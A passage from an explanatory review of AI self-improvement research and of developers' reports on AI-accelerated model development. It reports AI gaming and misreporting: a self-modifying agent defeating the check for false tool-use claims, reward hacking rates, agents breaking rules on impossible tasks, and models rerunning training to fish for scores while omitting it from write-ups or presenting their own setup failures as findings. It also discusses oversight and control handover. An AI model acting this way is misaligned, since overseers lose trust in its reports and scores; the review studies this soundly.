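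People still made many of the choices, and removing the score moved some of their influence into the instructions. For GPT, the stated goal was an agent "with greater ability to improve agents, including itself". For DeepSeek, the researchers wrote a different goal that put task-solving first, and added four short paragraphs of design advice. They refined these texts over several pilot searches by reading what the agents did. They also fixed the models, the limits on each session, the number of generations and the loop that runs the model and its tools.

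### Editable selection rules

In most self-editing systems, a fixed rule determines which version to build on next. AIDE² is a partial exception. Its research agents can rewrite how they choose among their own solutions, but not how the outer loop chooses among agents.

A side experiment in Hyperagents also let the system rewrite the outer rule, but this showed no clear gain over random choice. The confidence interval for the test score was 0.387 to 0.512 with the editable rule and 0.407 to 0.432 with random choice, so letting the system change the rule seems to have made the result less predictable.

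One reason may be that the newest agent always chose the parents, regardless of how good that agent was. A careless rewrite could therefore distort the selection until a later agent repaired it. The agents' rules also became complicated. Some, for example, raised the weight on exploration by 40% when recent scores had barely varied. People still wrote the starting rule and the test that supplied the scores.

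### Evaluators that change with the agents

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the judges improve alongside the agents they judge. Each entry in their archive contains task agents, evaluators and a meta-agent that can edit all of them. The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. The system freezes one evaluator, which grades every task agent for the whole epoch.
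2. Meanwhile the search produces new evaluators and scores them on examples with known answers, such as real decisions on conference papers or human marks for proofs.
3. At the end of the epoch, the best new evaluator replaces the old one, but only if it scores higher on those examples.
4. The system deletes every record that depended on the old evaluator, because marks from two judges aren't on the same scale.

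A replacement can still be a mistake if the scores are noisy, but not a large one. Let Q(e) be the true accuracy of evaluator e, and suppose that each measured score is within η of it. The new evaluator measured at least as well as the old one. In the worst case the measurement flattered the new one by η and undersold the old one by η, so

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

With η = 0.03, a replacement can lose at most 0.06.

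The clearest gain was on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, where the changing evaluator was a code reviewer that supplemented the benchmark's own tests. The best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the same kind of search with fixed evaluators. The two performed about equally at equal search cost, but the search with fixed evaluators then found nothing better, while the other kept improving. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 112 test attempts, in which case the lead would be eight attempts.

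Results without an objective test are harder to interpret. On writing olympiad proofs, both searches averaged 3.73 marks out of 7 at the end of the cheaper comparison. A later agent reached 4.33 and a human-built prover scored 4.07, with standard errors of about 0.4. On writing research papers, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the new system's papers and 21.8% of the other's, at about the same search cost. The strictest reviewer accepted only 2% of the new system's papers and 1% of the other's. Nobody showed the papers to human reviewers, so these figures measure only how well an AI writer satisfies AI judges.

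The project also exposed a flaw in fixed AI judges. A reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of the papers in the human dataset and 29% to 31% of the AI-written ones. It treated the two groups about equally, but conferences had accepted half of the human papers, so it was too strict with both. It was also less accurate overall than the earlier, more lenient reviewer.

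In the reward-design task with the four-legged robot, Iacob and colleagues kept the judge the same but changed the practice, putting an obstacle in the robot's path that grew as the search went on. All five runs produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five when the practice stayed the same. This supports the idea that fixed practice stops helping. But because people, not the agent, decided how the practice should change, it doesn't show that agents have to choose their own.

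People fixed the examples with known answers, the scoring code and the rule for replacing evaluators. *VeriEvolve* (2026) describes the same arrangement in several projects. In one, agents that write proofs in the language Lean change their own benchmark, but the Lean proof checker stays fixed. *VeriEvolve*'s own system writes evaluators without using a benchmark's official checker, then uses that checker to decide which evaluators to admit. In each case, changes are still ultimately checked against an outside standard, much as the Gödel machine has to justify any new utility function by the old one.

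### Why people keep the outer parts fixed

Zhang and colleagues say they kept the evaluator, the task data and (in the main Hyperagents experiments) the selection rule out of the agents' reach to keep the experiments safe, prevent agents from gaming the evaluation and make runs comparable.

The simplest reason to keep the test fixed is that scores stay comparable. If the test changes between round 10 and round 50, a higher score at round 50 could come from a better agent or an easier test. Iacob and colleagues had to delete records because of this problem, and then used more computation to regrade old work.

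Gaming is the more serious reason, and it doesn't require any intent to cheat. Suppose that 2% of an agent's edits happen to make an editable test easier. Over 80 rounds, the chance of at least one such edit is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. If a real improvement adds two points and an easier test adds twenty, a search that keeps the highest score will keep the easier test and build on it. Chen and colleagues give an example that looks like a mild case of this, in which a model's own judge accepted more and more while hidden accuracy stayed flat.

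People can also check a fixed test by reading the evaluator carefully before a run starts. If the evaluator changes dozens of times during the run, they would need another evaluator they trust to check it.

### Evidence on cheating

In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the auditing agent flagged five attempts at cheating in 117 runs. All five failed because the hidden tests were isolated from the agents. GPT-5.3-Codex made at least three of the attempts, and those three scored 0.017, 0.060 and 0.135.

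Lu and colleagues also tested whether their auditor could recognise cheating. When they told models to look for weaknesses in the evaluation, the models nearly always refused. They then set a task that an agent couldn't complete properly because it lacked a necessary resource, and the agent broke the rules in seven of eight trials. A human annotator agreed with the auditor on all eight. The sample is small, but it suggests that models are more likely to cheat when given an impossible goal than when explicitly asked to.

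The researchers gave the DGM the goal of stopping agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. One version got a perfect score by defeating the check that detected such claims, without solving the problem. People found this by inspecting the changes by hand.

AIDE² suggests the opposite. Srikanth and colleagues gave several of its agents 38 tasks that involved speeding up small pieces of GPU code, a kind of work the system had never practised. The agents could measure the speed of each piece on its own. The researchers then put the code into full training programs and counted a case as reward hacking when the measured gain didn't carry over as it should.

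| Agent | Reward hacking rate | Cases out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Best agent at step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Best agent at step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Human-built production agent | 39% | 15 |

The fall from 21 cases to 12 is probably real. The final agent leads the human-built one by three cases, which could easily be chance. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites reduced the rate. One candidate is a sentence that an engineer could add to any agent in a minute. In every code-writing prompt, the final agent includes a reminder that a private test will score the result and that robust solutions are better.

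*SpecBench* (2026) also compares a visible measure with a more realistic one, but it reports the opposite trend. Across thousands of runs with three leading models on GPU code and algorithm design, the share of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 optimization steps to 57.8% after 100.

### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. The Meta-Agent Challenge counts attempts to break explicit rules. AIDE² and *SpecBench* count score gains that don't carry over beyond the test being optimized, which can happen even when an agent follows the rules.

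The *SpecBench* trend also follows agents as they work longer on one visible score, while the AIDE² trend compares successive agents, each of which had to beat its predecessor on a hidden score. An agent that chases the visible score usually scores lower on the hidden one, so it tends to be rejected, as happened with about a quarter of AIDE²'s rejected rewrites. In the DGM's tool-use experiment, by contrast, an agent that defeated the check got the best score available.

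This is the most plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it directly. Researchers could do so by running AIDE² twice, selecting on the visible score in one run and the hidden score in the other, and comparing how often the resulting agents reward hack on unseen tasks.

If the explanation is right, a hidden test discourages only the cheating it can detect. A shortcut that raises both the visible and the hidden score would pass, and the loop would spread it to every later agent. Even after an unusually careful selection process, the final AIDE² agent failed on 12 of 38 tasks.

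### Self-modification against oversight

Zhang and colleagues say that keeping the outer parts fixed makes experiments more stable and safer, but prevents the system from improving how it searches or evaluates, which may be one reason that progress levelled off. Every real system has some fixed boundary, if only its hardware. Zhang and colleagues would like systems to be able to change more of themselves over time, including the search loop, the evaluation and eventually the machine they run on.

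They also warn that a system that can change more of itself may change faster than people can audit it. They expect safeguards such as isolated computers and human review to come under strain as systems improve. Hiding the test tasks stops answers from leaking, but an agent can still exploit weaknesses in the practice score. They conclude that safety will increasingly depend on how well the evaluation measures what people want.

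A fixed test can also be flawed. The AI paper reviewer in Hyperagents learned to predict real conference decisions, which reflect whatever biases the human reviewers had, and a system that optimizes for such a target can make those biases worse. Someone has to revise the test from time to time, and people disagree about who should.

Liu and van der Schaar warn that an agent with complete control could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values, so they suggest sharing the work. People could set goals and limits while the agent manages its learning, or hand over control gradually as the agent proves trustworthy. They also want hard limits on unsafe behaviour, continued monitoring and tools that let people trace the agent's decisions.

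Proposals to hand control to AI agents gradually leave one difficulty unresolved. To decide that an agent has earned more control, people need evidence about its judgement that the agent couldn't have influenced. The final test is therefore the part to hand over last, if at all. The experiments so far are consistent with this order. Systems have had some success choosing their own edits and even improving their own judges, but only while people kept a separate standard for checking the results.

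## What AI developers and outside observers report

In experiments so far, researchers could usually list what an AI system had changed and what they themselves had kept fixed. That is much harder at the companies that build the leading models, where AI systems and large staffs work on the same code and outsiders see little of who did what.

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a review of the evidence written for RAND, an American policy research institute. Several leading laboratories report that AI writes most of their new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. No laboratory or chip maker systematically reports how much of its research AI does, how much computing goes to experiments directed by AI, or how much of each model's improvement comes from AI-generated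 ideas. The last figure matters most here, because it would show whether AI is designing new systems or mostly building what people designed.

AI systems can influence their successors even if nobody asks them to design one. Research agents already have insider access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who compromised such an agent could subtly shape later systems.

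### What developers say they have handed over

Anthropic has published the most figures. The Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports the company's statement that Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code Anthropic published in May 2026, up from "low single digits" before Claude Code launched in February 2025. That share doesn't show who made the design decisions. The model writes the code whether an engineer asks for one precisely described function or for a faster training program, but it makes far more of the decisions in the second case.

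Another Anthropic figure comes closer to measuring design. In September 2026 the company said that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. People still write that prompt, and Anthropic decides which tasks meet the definition.

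The same month, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Elon Musk had said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's models, though this was not a measurement.

None of these reports claims full autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and states, "We are not there yet". Other companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into model development. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that recursive self-improvement in this looser sense has been going on for years, since developers use each generation of models to help write the code for the next. *When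 AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that some observers see the start of a feedback loop where others see people using tools. Much of this disagreement is about the definition, so both groups could accept every figure above.

### How much faster the work goes

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the most detailed outside estimate. From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers interviewed Anthropic staff and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

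METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Its researchers also gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

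Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models, gave lower figures. The Opus 5.5 card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times and the Haiku 5.5 card about 1.7 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku card's mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models, so the three figures do not form a single trend.

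Employees reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Both this figure and METR's could in principle be right. If AI makes half of the work of developing a model 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 1/2 + 1/24, or 13/24, of the original time, which is only about 1.8 times as fast. Experiments that have to wait for chips are an obvious candidate for the unchanged half.

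But the figure of 12 is probably inaccurate, and METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had made similar criticisms in May of a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. The tools are far better now, but people may be no better at estimating the time they save.

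METR's estimate is also a first rough sign that the feedback in Burtsev's model exists, but it is not evidence that the feedback is strong enough to amplify itself.

### What a company's own account can establish

Some self-reports are counts. A company can search its records for who wrote each piece of code, and an auditor with access could repeat the search. Others, such as the 26%, are classifications that depend on how the company defines the categories. The polls record impressions. All three kinds may be honest, but only counts are easy for an outsider to verify.

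People often suspect AI companies of exaggerating. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market launch, in which the company hoped to be valued at $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but the companies it works with give it free access to models.

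METR compared Anthropic's August public risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That makes simple hype a poor explanation, but it also means that readers of the public report would have been misled.

The redactions are a more serious problem. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give other developers a roadmap. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions probably cover the evidence that would show whether AI contributed ideas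 or only labour, and METR says that readers have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

### Whether an AI-designed change has reached a released model

The closest public case is AlphaEvolve, built by Google DeepMind. In May 2025 the company reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. The change made that step 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

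A system therefore improved the process that produces its own successors. But the new method computes the same product as the old one, only faster, so the resulting model does not reason differently. The two percentages also imply that the step took only about 5% of training time, which limits how much speeding it up further could help.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI as saying that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex let the company's team "improve training and support the deployment of later versions". This is AI assistance with a model's own training, but the quoted passage contains no claim that the model changed its network architecture or how it reasons.

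No developer seems to have publicly documented a released model with a network architecture or reasoning method that an AI system proposed. The agent-designed networks described earlier had at most a few billion weights and were published as research. An undisclosed case could easily exist, since a company that found a better architecture would have good commercial reasons not to disclose its origin. But according to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which suggests that such a case would be unusual.

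### Tests on real research work

Outside tests can get around some of the secrecy, because the testers choose the tasks and see all the results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. People grade the output against the standard for an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

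*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each averaged 65% in October 2026. The models may have met the easier requirements first, so they were not necessarily two-thirds of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little output that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A careful researcher would have looked at the empty outputs and fixed the setup.

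*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that the newer models did not meet the standard on any of the six tasks either. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the main findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, and Epoch had already dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try.

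*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that bears more directly on whether AI could design its successor. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new training method, then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-designed method from 2026 that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human-designed method's gains after the testers adjusted for slower training and excluded improvements from repeated runs. Fable 5's method achieved none.

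Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model) but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Wu and colleagues' error budget is meant to prevent gains from such repeated attempts.

Newer models that had apparently memorised the paper still fell short of the original result, and so did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text. The agents therefore had trouble carrying out an idea as well as finding one. However, Epoch chose a method that had already worked, and many human teams with the same brief would also have failed to match it. The test also had only one target method, which is a small sample.

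In a third test, agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' authors reviewed the results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. Over six days, the agents read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They were poor at deciding which hypothesis deserved computing time and at abandoning one that had failed. The authors may have judged rival answers to their own questions harshly, but automated reviewers also never accepted one agent's drafts outright in ten rounds of revision, and the agent kept going in the same direction.

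### Why famous theorems came first

These results seem odd given AI's record in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In November, Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean proof checker's community certified the proof the next day.

Much of the explanation is that a computer can check a formal proof. Suppose each attempt at a hard theorem has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. Among 10,000 independent attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and the checker will separate the successes from the 9,990 or so failures, so the agents don't need to judge their own work well. The checker also identifies the failed step, which helps an agent repair an almost correct proof.

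If a research agent writes 10,000 plans for a new training method, someone has to train models to find out which is best. The scores are noisy, and a small model's results may not hold for a large one. It may take years to find out whether the research question was worth asking. An agent that prefers its own output to better human work will also choose badly among its own plans.

Parts of AI research are like proving theorems, though. Attempts to make a program run faster can be scored quickly and fairly reliably, which may be why AlphaEvolve's contribution to Gemini was a speedup. Automated research could advance a long way if developers can turn more of their work into tasks that can be measured well. To help track this, Epoch AI has published a list of AI research tasks in six categories, because progress on the tasks that are easiest to measure is a poor guide to progress on the rest.

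### Forecasts and the sceptics

The most quoted statements are forecasts, while all the measurements cover the recent past. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, estimates a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without people. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings could mean less than a year. METR's researchers saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but said that they had changed their minds about this several times and were not confident.

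Anthropic's published view is more cautious than Clark's. *When AI builds itself* sets out three scenarios, and *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the company considers the middle one most likely. In that scenario, AI keeps speeding up the engineering while people stay in control of research. These goals and probabilities are not results, and they differ partly because they refer to different events.

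In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Sergiu Klainerman (2026), a mathematician known for work on black holes, doubts that AI self-improvement will become fully autonomous. He accepts that systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine improve parts of their own machinery, but argues that they pursue objectives people gave them, while the great advances in science changed the framework itself. "What is the loss function for discovering algebra, calculus, evolution", he asks, where the loss function is the score that training tries to minimise.

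Klainerman's mathematical example is the equation of degree five. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve it. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries of the solutions. Galois's theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians largely forgot Abel's proof. Klainerman expects AI to produce more results like Abel's and major changes in the design of AI to remain human work for the foreseeable future.

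Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist, predicts by contrast that within a few years AI will be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions. The evidence so far fits Klainerman's description of current systems, since agents that design networks and harnesses mostly recombine known parts, but it supports his forecast less well. Biological evolution selects only for leaving descendants, yet it produced eyes. Self-improvement may not require conceptual breakthroughs like Galois's either, if ordinary engineering is enough to keep research accelerating for years.

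Conitzer bases a related reply on a small experiment. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did so from a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, with some success. The resulting model was poor, and the exercise shows only that AI can execute the steps, without showing that it can invent new ones. But Conitzer points out that researchers sometimes find good ideas by trying many things, and that scale matters so much that a few algorithmic improvements might let an AI train a model more capable than itself.

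Klainerman's comparison with the origin of life is harder to answer. Chemists can make many of a cell's components separately, but nobody has assembled them into a self-sustaining cell, and reactions that work alone can fail when other compounds are present. AI systems can now write training code, design small networks and rewrite their own harnesses under human direction. Srikanth and colleagues used their ignition test to check whether one such improvement helps produce the next, but the result was inconclusive.
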